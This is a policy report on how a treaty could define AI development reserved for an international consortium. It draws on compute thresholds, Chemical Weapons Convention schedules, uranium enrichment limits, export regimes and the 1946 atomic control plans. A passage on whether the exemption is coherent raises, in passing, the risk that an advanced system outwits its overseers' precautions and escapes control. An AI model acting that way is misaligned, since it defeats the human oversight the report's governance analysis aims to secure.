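# Chemical schedules, enrichment levels and export-control parameters as models for defining reserved frontier AI

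## What a definition of reserved AI has to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that states hand the most advanced development to one international body and forbid it to everyone else. In this report, "the consortium" means that body, and "reserved activity" means the work that only it may do.

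The whole scheme depends on how the treaty defines reserved AI. A company in Toronto or Shenzhen has to be able to work out whether a model it plans to train is lawful before it spends the money, and inspectors who distrust the company have to be able to check its answer. The term "advanced AI" is too vague for either purpose. Because the technology moves quickly, states also need a way to revise the definition without renegotiating the treaty. States have had to write definitions of this kind for chemicals, uranium, missiles and computers in arms control, and their successes and failures are the best evidence available on how to write one for AI.

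### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) state the idea most plainly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be a highly secure facility, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, mainly by requiring cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Most developers train their models on machines rented from these companies.

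The text is inconsistent about what it reserves. One sentence gives MAGIC sole authority over research "beyond a defined capability level", but two sentences later the monopoly covers training "above a certain threshold of computing power". A capability level describes what a finished model can do, not how much computing power went into making it. The enforcement plan uses only computing power.

The paper gives a number for that threshold only in a footnote, which suggests 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Another footnote proposes counting the total computation in a model's training run, with a lower threshold for oversight than for prohibition. The paper does not define what counts as one run. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, renames it and trains it further with the same amount again, the text does not settle whether that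 is one forbidden run or two lawful ones.

The other gap is how the threshold would be amended. Hausenloy and colleagues expect algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less computation, so they would have MAGIC lower the threshold over time. They do not specify the procedure, the evidence required, the notice given, or what happens to a model that somebody trained lawfully the year before. The companion paper by Miotti (2023), *Taking control*, goes a little further. It moves the 10^24 figure into the main text, makes MAGIC responsible for setting and updating it, and has the signatories meet at least once a year to discuss changes. MAGIC would still make the decision, so it would both hold the monopoly and determine what the monopoly covers. Miotti gives states neither a vote nor a right to object, which seems a strange arrangement for them to accept.

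Hausenloy and colleagues state that they leave aside the specific rules a ban would need, so these gaps are intentional, and filling them is the drafter's job.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and identifies three, including MAGIC, that would reserve work above some threshold for an international laboratory. MAGIC sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a second proposal sets it at 10^23, and the third uses a "tolerable" level of risk without giving a number. Other plans for international AI projects need no such threshold. For example, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers pool their computers, researchers and data to compete with American and Chinese developers, which does not require defining what those developers may not do.

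### Proxies and their errors

Impairment is hard to measure at the roadside, so laws against impaired driving use blood alcohol instead. Blood alcohol is a proxy, a measurable property that a rule uses in place of the danger it aims to limit. A proxy with a value attached, such as 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, is a control parameter, which determines whether the control applies.

Any such rule makes two kinds of error. Over-inclusion is catching harmless activity, such as a driver at 0.6 who would have got home safely. Under-inclusion is missing dangerous activity, such as a sober driver who has not slept for thirty hours. Changing the limit reduces some of one error but adds some of the other. Even the strictest alcohol limit would miss the sleepless driver, so catching him requires a second rule.

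For AI, the most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the MAGIC limit of 10^24. Training one with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and is forbidden. Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware used. A thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

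Training compute is used as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. They also report the objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature.

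A compute threshold alone can make both errors. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unaffected, but a narrow system trained with enough compute would still be prohibited. A developer with better methods can also train a dangerous model while staying under the threshold. Miotti reverses the two errors, writing that a threshold set too low would let AGI appear outside MAGIC and one set too high would delay safe work. In fact, a low threshold over-includes and a high one under-includes.

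### Four older lines

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, is a binding treaty with 193 member states. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must impose the same ban on people and companies under their jurisdiction. The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three annexed lists, called schedules, each with its own set of duties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, carries out inspections.

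Several legal instruments use 20 per cent enrichment as a technical boundary. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Below 20 per cent the material is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and from 20 per cent upwards it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the distinction when it inspects nuclear material, mostly under binding agreements made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties. Inspectors examine HEU more closely, but the treaty does not forbid states to produce it.

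Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 with common export guidelines. It now has 35 members. The regime is not legally binding, so each member makes a political commitment and carries it out through national export law. It covers missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and its best-known threshold is the ability to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

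The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996, after Western states disbanded the committee they had used to control sales to the Soviet bloc. It has 42 members, including Russia, and is also a political commitment rather than a treaty. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many entries on its control lists, including some for computers, depend on performance figures.

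These four do not all work the same way, which limits what a drafter can take from each. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids an activity anywhere in a member state, while the missile regime and Wassenaar restrict only transfers. A French engineer may design a missile of any range for the French government, and the 300-kilometre figure matters only when the missile, its parts or its plans are to leave the country.

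A mistake in an export list does less harm than a mistake in the consortium's definition. If a Wassenaar entry is too broad, an exporter has to apply for a licence and wait, whereas a laboratory caught by an overly broad definition of reserved AI has to shut a project down, perhaps under threat of prosecution. Export arrangements also have no inspectors, so their history provides little evidence about whether a definition holds up against someone determined to cheat. It does include decades of practice in writing technical definitions that a licensing officer can apply, and many cases where industry advanced past the thresholds.

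The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the AI case, but it is not a full model either, because it bans chemical weapons for everyone, whereas the consortium would do the work it denies to others. The nearest precedent for such an arrangement is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 but which was never created.

### Five tests for a line

A good line for reserved AI would pass all of the following tests. It is doubtful that any line can.

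1. **It tracks the danger.** Work above the line should really be more dangerous than work below it, and should stay so as methods change. Training compute passes this test only roughly.
2. **People can know in advance which side they are on.** A developer can estimate training compute from its own plans. It cannot run a capability test on a model that does not exist yet. Hausenloy and colleagues make a related complaint about schemes that evaluate a system only after training, since by then the dangerous thing is already there.
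3. **Inspectors can verify it.** Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which helps. But MAGIC leans on the records of cloud companies, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside landlord to keep them.
4. **It resists design just below it.** A cap of 10^24 invites runs of 9 × 10^23. That does little harm if the model is only slightly weaker than a forbidden one. It does a great deal if the developer can make up the difference afterwards with further training that nobody counts. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts still disagree on whether a threshold should include such later work.
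5. **States can change it in time.** Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. What took 10^24 FLOP then takes 1.25 × 10^23 after three years. An amendment that needs two years of ratification would arrive when the old line was already four times too high.

The tests conflict. The first favours measuring what a model can do, while the second and third favour measuring what went into it, which is probably why drafters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its later draft agreement, keep returning to compute. Thresholds can also be amended too often. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions for revising them that range from once a year to every couple of months, and a developer whose training run lasts three months could not plan around a threshold that changes every two months.

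### Agreements in force in November 2026

No agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 reserves any part of AI development for an international body.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, would be binding. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to the Hungarian report *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026). The convention aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so even in force it would not create a monopoly. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai. Whatever powers its members give it,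 the treaty binds only its parties, so it cannot close a field to other countries.

Recent American commitments take other forms. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The declaration is closer to the Wassenaar Arrangement than to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

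Washington and Beijing have also discussed AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covered the two leaders' September agreement. In mid-November, though, VOA described a planned mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents as not yet operational. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement limits how armies use AI but does not restrict its development.

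The prospects for anything stronger look poor for now. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month that the United States opposes any global regulation of AI and will not allow it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, so a compute threshold that did not apply there would reserve very little.

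## Naming who may carry out the reserved activity

A treaty that reserves AI development has to state who may carry it out and on what conditions. Two arms-control texts have done this for other technologies. The American plan of 1946 would have given dangerous atomic energy activities to a single international body. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member state make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, subject to inspection.

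### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that heats a city can also make plutonium, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. The consultants proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority should run such reactors. Anyone else's reactor would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector would only have to find it.

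The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into weapons. This included plants that could solve one of these problems only after "subtle alterations". Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a bomb-maker cannot use the ore without a plant to process it.

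According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which reprints the relevant chapter, the Authority alone would have carried out four kinds of work:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research and development on atomic explosives.

Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, run power reactors of up to a million kilowatts. The Authority would own the reactor fuel and lease it out. The licence and lease would give its staff a right of access, according to Atomic Archive's chapter on the Authority's functions. The consultants did not want the Authority to control more than security required, because they expected a total monopoly to lose public support.

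### Denaturing

Power reactors were the hardest case, since they need a lot of fissile material. The consultants thought nations could run them safely on "denatured" fuel. Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, which makes it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel. The two isotopes have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. For uranium-235 the denaturant is uranium-238, and the 20 per cent line between LEU and HEU reflects the same idea.

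The consultants considered an installation safe if its material was both denatured and too small in amount for a bomb, provided the installation did not make large quantities of bomb material itself. With some supervision, denaturing or small quantity alone might be enough. They considered large amounts of material that was not denatured always dangerous. They estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They admitted that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable, though they thought this doubtful.

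The government released the report on 28 March. The public heard a stronger claim about denaturing than the report made, and Time magazine called the statement on it the "heart & soul" of the report. On 9 April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists corrected this impression in the Department of State's *State Department response to questions of atomic material* (1946). Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the report.

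The scientists said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A state would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But if it might already have such a plant, other states would be unwise to count on even one year. The scientists added that some denatured explosives would still work, but with much less effect.

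The claim about plutonium proved the least accurate. Plutonium from power reactors contains isotopes that tend to start the chain reaction too early, and the consultants had expected these to make it unsuitable for weapons. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), tests in the late 1940s demonstrated bomb designs that overcame the problem, and power-reactor plutonium can produce an explosion of several kilotons or more.

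Denaturing was a reliable proxy only while nobody had a hidden separation plant or a better bomb design. A training-compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness if it excludes later training.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. They wanted the Authority's charter to define the clear cases and provide a way to reclassify activities as knowledge changed. Some changes might need approval from individual nations, others only from a UN body such as the Security Council, and the Authority could decide the rest itself. The consultants called this one of the difficult problems and did not solve it, but they gave states more say than the MAGIC papers do.

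### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American proposal based on the report. In the speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the report's division between dangerous work, reserved for the Authority, and work that others could do under licence. He required "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, so the Authority would not have to own all of them. He remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. His main addition was a set of penalties that no great power could veto.

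The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report on the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the US Department of Energy's official history, *international control*, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 adds that the United States wanted Soviet territory opened to inspectors before it gave up its own weapons.

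These disputes were about power and timing, and no state ever had to apply the line between safe and dangerous work. The plan is therefore a useful drafting model, but it provides no evidence that an international monopoly can be run.

### Schedule 1 production

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers evidence for a more modest arrangement. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin, which are closest to weapons and have little peaceful use. States still need small amounts, for example to test gas masks and antidotes.

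The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make or hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities that those purposes can justify. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether by making it, importing it or taking it from old weapons stocks.

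A state can break one limit without breaking the other. If it makes 600 kilograms, uses it all and makes another 600 in the same year, it exceeds the annual limit but never holds more than 600 kilograms. If it makes 600 kilograms a year for two years and uses none of it, it stays within the annual limit but exceeds the limit on holdings.

The treaty also limits where production takes place:

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Annual limit | Declared and inspected? |
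|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national one-tonne ceiling | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

The table has a small drafting error. Laboratories may make less than 100 grams and approved facilities more than 100 grams, which leaves out a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams. An AI threshold should use "or more" for the upper category so that the exact figure is covered.

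The single small-scale facility has limits on its equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits when the plant is idle, so they do not have to rely only on its production records.

The drafters also had to exclude this facility from the treaty's definition of a "chemical weapons production facility" (text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention). An AI treaty would need a similar exclusion for the consortium's site.

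A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, at least 180 days before the facility begins work, and give the same notice of planned changes. Each year the state declares what the facility did in the previous year and what it expects to make in the next. The facility must accept regular inspections and monitoring instruments, under an agreement that sets out the procedures. At the smaller declared facilities, inspectors also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

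Few states use this right. OPCW (2024) counted 24 that had declared Schedule 1 facilities, and 21 of those states had filed their plans for 2025. The British facility is at the Porton Down defence laboratory, and the government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* records an OPCW inspection there that year.

### What a consortium could take from each

The 1946 plan would have given the right to do dangerous work to one world body, while the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it to every member state. A consortium would follow the 1946 plan in this respect, because it would lose its monopoly if every state could run one small frontier AI project.

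The convention is the better model for limiting how much the holder may do, because its one-tonne limit leaves very little room for argument. Barnard and colleagues put no numerical limit on the Authority. They advised it to keep its stocks of bomb material as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed, which is much more open to dispute.

Someone drafting AI rules could not simply copy the one-tonne limit, however. The harm a nerve agent can do grows with the amount, so a small quantity poses limited danger. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who steals one copy can make more. A limit on the consortium would therefore have to cover the size or capabilities of any model it trains, as well as the number of copies it runs.

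The convention also separates the producer from the inspector, since states make the chemicals and the OPCW checks them. Under the 1946 proposal, the Authority would have inspected everyone else, and a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would have overseen the Authority much as a congressional committee oversees a government agency. This would have provided political supervision, but the consultants did not propose a separate technical inspectorate to check the Authority's own stocks. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency for MAGIC in passing, but don't explain who would run it or whether it could order MAGIC to stop.

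### Is the exemption coherent?

Some critics think that no conditions could justify an exemption for a consortium. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The treaty needs a line because nobody knows how to build AI beyond some point without losing control of it.
2. Whether people lose control depends on the AI system. It does not depend on whether a company, an army or an international body built it.
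3. If the line is low enough that work just above it is clearly safe, states will want to cross it for projects they consider vital, and safety gives no reason to stop them.
4. If the line is high enough that work above it may be unsafe, that work is unsafe for the consortium too.
5. An exemption is therefore either impossible to defend or dangerous, and the treaty should forbid the work to everyone.

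The third step is the weakest, because states would be just as tempted to cross any low line if the treaty had no exemption. It also makes sense to stop developers before they reach the danger, since nobody knows exactly where it begins and a developer already training larger models may pass that point before inspectors notice. But the critics have a fair political point, because it is easier to persuade a government to give up something that nobody may do than something that a rival institution is doing with the government's money.

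The fourth step follows only if the second is true, and defenders of a consortium reject the second because they think the risk of the work depends on who does it. Barnard and colleagues argued in 1946 that dangerous activities would be "far less dangerous" under an international organisation because nations would no longer be competing. Hausenloy and colleagues add specific precautions for AI. MAGIC would keep its machines off the internet, vet and monitor its staff, and begin with models no more capable than existing ones. It would also stop building a system if it could not prove it safe, whereas a company that expects a competitor to overtake it has strong reasons to continue.

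The 1946 consultants also argued against banning the work for everyone, because they thought an agency with only police duties would soon fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers. An AI inspectorate that had never worked with advanced models might have the same trouble, but gaining that experience would mean doing some of the dangerous work.

The most important assumption behind this reply is that the consortium's precautions would hold against a system that may be better than the staff at finding ways around them. The comparison with 1946 hides this assumption. Plutonium does nothing until somebody puts it in a bomb, so the danger came mostly from its owners' intentions, and ending national rivalry would have removed much of it. Ending the AI race would reduce haste and deliberate misuse, but it would not by itself prevent a system from escaping the control of careful people.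 Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence so far for the safer designs they hope to build.

It also assumes that the consortium would stop when it should. Its member states would expect new medicines and large economic gains, and its scientists would want to continue. The promise to stop is more believable if someone outside the consortium can enforce it.

Finally, the reply holds only if the site stays secure, even against the consortium's own members. Barnard and colleagues expected that a nation might seize the Authority's plants on its territory, so they wanted to spread the plants around the world so that other countries would still have their own. MAGIC's preferred design is a single site, so a host government that seized it would have everything. Spreading copies of the models across several countries would restore the balance, but it would also give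 thieves more places to steal from. The research could also leak. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that releasing a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more capable.

The exemption is coherent because security and oversight can change the risk of the same work, but they may not reduce it enough. A drafter can partly address this by giving the consortium its own, higher limit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for Schedule 1 producers. Everyone else would stop at the lower limit, and the consortium would need a vote of the member states, informed by independent inspectors, to exceed the higher one. This works only if some AI development is too risky for competing companies but acceptable under the consortium's precautions. If nobody can show that such development exists, the critics are right and the treaty should forbid the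 work to everyone.

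## Sorting items by hazard and commercial use

The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals works only because the Chemical Weapons Convention lists those chemicals. To choose them, the negotiators considered how useful each chemical would be as a weapon and how much industry needs it. They also kept the lists separate from the ban, so an unlisted chemical can still be a chemical weapon.

### The general purpose criterion

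Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The article defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition covers chemicals of any origin, including plant poisons. The rule also covers precursors, the chemicals that react at any stage in making a toxic one.

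Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the type and quantity of a chemical must both suit its permitted purpose. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written before the treaty entered into force, gives the example of police who use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it. As for quantity, a waterworks has an obvious reason to hold a month's supply of chlorine, but an army depot with no water to treat has no such reason to hold hundreds of tonnes. Inspectors can compare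 the type and quantity of a chemical with the use its owner claims, even though they cannot observe the owner's intentions.

Under Article II of the treaty, a new nerve agent is illegal from the day somebody makes it as a weapon. If the treaty banned only listed chemicals, the agent would be legal until states added it to the list.

But inspectors cannot decide where to look from the criterion alone. Many household products are toxic in a large enough dose, and no inspectorate could check everyone who owns them. The schedules therefore list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. An ink factory may lawfully use thiodiglycol, a solvent on Schedule 2. An artillery shell filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon, although chlorine is on no schedule.

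The lists have some effects beyond inspection. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to the production limits described earlier, and no scheduled chemical can qualify as a riot control agent. The lists may also influence officials more than the drafters wanted. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, most governments were likely to look at the schedules to decide which chemicals count as weapons.

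Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility combines hazard and commercial use without relying only on a list. States must close and then destroy these facilities, apart from a few that they may convert to peaceful use. The definition covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, and plants that make any other chemical suitable for weapons if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year. A plant built for a newly invented agent would therefore be covered before anyone had listed the agent. The definition leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne a year, and declared and inspected plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 per cent of output.

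### The guidelines for each schedule

The annex gives criteria for placing a chemical on each schedule. Most concern hazard, and the last one for each schedule concerns commercial use.

| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons history | Someone has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon | Not a criterion | Someone has made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon |
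| Toxicity and related properties | Would enable use as a weapon | Could enable use as a weapon | Might enable use as a weapon |
| Structure | Closely resembles a toxic chemical on Schedule 1, with similar properties | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Role as a precursor | Can be used in the final production stage of a toxic Schedule 1 chemical | Can be used in a final-stage reaction for, or is important in making, a Schedule 1 or toxic Schedule 2 chemical | Is important in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
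| Commercial use | Little or no permitted use | No large-scale commercial production | Possible large-scale commercial production |

The hazard wording weakens from "would" in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3. The annex sets no numerical threshold for toxicity and does not weight the criteria. States must consider all the criteria, but a chemical does not have to meet every one. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators also considered the harm to industry and whether inspectors could verify compliance, although neither appears in the guidelines.

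Two competent chemists could therefore apply the guidelines to the same chemical and reach different answers. This does little harm to companies, which only need to check the finished list. The guidelines are for the states that write the list, who need room for judgement. Under an AI treaty, states could likewise weigh broad criteria when they set a threshold, while developers would see only the resulting number.

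The guidelines don't clearly place chemicals that have a weapons history and a small market. One example is BZ, a drug that causes confusion and hallucinations. The United States once filled munitions with it, which is a reason to put it on Schedule 1, but it also had commercial uses. The negotiators put it on Schedule 2 and marked it with an asterisk, which gives it lower thresholds. A site must declare BZ above 1 kilogram a year, compared with 100 kilograms for the other toxic chemicals on that schedule.

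### Five chemicals

Sarin is easy to classify because hazard and commercial use both point to Schedule 1. It is a nerve agent that states developed as a weapon, and industry has no use for it.

**Thiodiglycol** is harder to place. It can be used in the last stage of making mustard gas, so there is a case on hazard alone for putting it on Schedule 1 with the gas itself. But *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), an industry handbook from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, includes it among commonly used or traded chemicals. Schedule 1's one-tonne national limit would have disrupted that trade, while Schedule 2 allows it to continue under inspection. The OPCW wall chart *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* uses mustard gas to show how the lists fit together. The gas is on Schedule 1, thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and thionyl chloride,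 a common industrial chemical that can also be used to make the gas, is on Schedule 3.

Phosgene probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. It meets the weapons-history criterion for Schedule 1, but it is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers use large amounts of it to make plastics.

Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on Schedule 1. Several states studied it as a weapon, but it never killed soldiers on the scale that phosgene did. It ranks higher than phosgene because it is extremely toxic and no industry depends on it. The handbook puts it among chemicals that companies do not commonly trade. The two cases show that a chemical's place on the schedules depends heavily on how much restricting it would disrupt industry, and that the schedules do not rank chemicals by the harm they have done.

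Chlorine is on none of the lists. German troops released it near Ypres in 1915, and OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine seems to meet the Schedule 3 criteria, since armies have used it as a weapon and companies make it in large quantities. The most likely reason for leaving it out is that inspections would have cost a lot and found little. The world produces tens of millions of tonnes a year for uses such as water treatment and plastics. Suppose a plant makes 200,000 tonnes a year and can account for its output to within 0.1 per cent. About 200 tonnes could go missing without anyone noticing, enough to fill about 200 large cylinders.

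Chlorine is also exempt from the treaty's routine checks on unlisted chemicals, which cover only carbon compounds, so routine inspections were never likely to give warning of a chlorine attack. The general purpose criterion still made the attack on Douma illegal, and the OPCW could investigate it.

### Thresholds and mixtures

A chemical's schedule determines how much of it a site can handle before the site has to report to its government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Above a larger quantity, the OPCW may inspect the site. The table gives annual quantities, and its mixture limits are the concentrations that the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) use for British companies.

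| Category | Activity that counts | Declare above | Inspect above | Mixtures count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 1% |
| Precursors on Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Above 30% |
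| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes | n/a |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes | n/a |

NACWC's *Thresholds* describes the inspection level as generally ten times the declaration level. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but less than seven for Schedule 3. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine have their own row because they are the elements most common in chemical weapons.

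Commercial use also affects which activities companies must declare. An ink maker that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it. A plastics company that uses phosgene bought from a domestic supplier does not have to, because companies report making, importing or exporting a Schedule 3 chemical, but not using it.

Several rules make it harder to stay just below a threshold. For Schedule 2, a site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one. A site that used two tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 would still have to declare in 2027, even if it had used none since. A company must also declare the coming year's activity in advance, and under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state must report any extra Schedule 2 activity at least five days before it begins.

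Under the British notes for Schedule 3, a site adds up the production of all its plants. If three plants expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same chemical, the total is 40 tonnes and the site must declare all three. Plants making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes stay below the threshold. The rule has a gap, because a company could make 20 tonnes at each of two sites and declare neither. The MAGIC papers do not specify whether the two parts of a split training run should be counted together.

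"Production" also includes some chemicals that a factory makes and immediately uses up in the next reaction. Phosgene made this way counts if it is stable enough that the factory could have collected it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for models that a company trains and uses internally but never releases.

Mixtures need separate treatment because many ordinary products contain small amounts of scheduled chemicals. For Schedule 2, the treaty text generally exempts low concentrations, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical create a risk, and it leaves the details to guidelines that the member states approve. The British notes set two tests, one for the concentration of the chemical and one for its weight. A company that makes 200 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 25 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical has 50 tonnes of the chemical but declares nothing, because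 the concentration is too low. At 35 per cent, it would have 70 tonnes and would have to declare. If it made only 80 tonnes of the stronger mixture, it would have 28 tonnes of the chemical, which is too little to require a declaration.

The rule applies to the concentration at any point in the operation, so a company cannot avoid the rule by diluting the product before sale. An AI rule could likewise apply to a model at its most capable stage, so weakening the released version would not exempt the original.

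The British limits also differ at exactly 30 per cent, where a mixture counts if the chemical is a Schedule 2 precursor but not if it is in Schedule 3. This will affect few companies, but a drafter should use the same wording for both limits.

### What industry had at stake

A chemical's schedule affects where companies can sell it. Since 2000, members of the convention have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. Schedule 3 chemicals can be sold to those states, but the exporting state has to obtain an end-user certificate and make sure the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes. When many countries had not yet joined the convention, moving a product from Schedule 3 to Schedule 2 could have closed some of its export markets.

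Inspections also take up companies' time and may expose trade secrets. The treaty therefore limits routine inspections of each Schedule 2 site to two a year and 96 hours each, unless both sides agree to extend a visit. The OPCW must give the state at least 48 hours' notice, protect confidential information and avoid undue intrusion. Developing countries worried that inspections would hold back their chemical industries, so the negotiators added a paragraph to reassure them.

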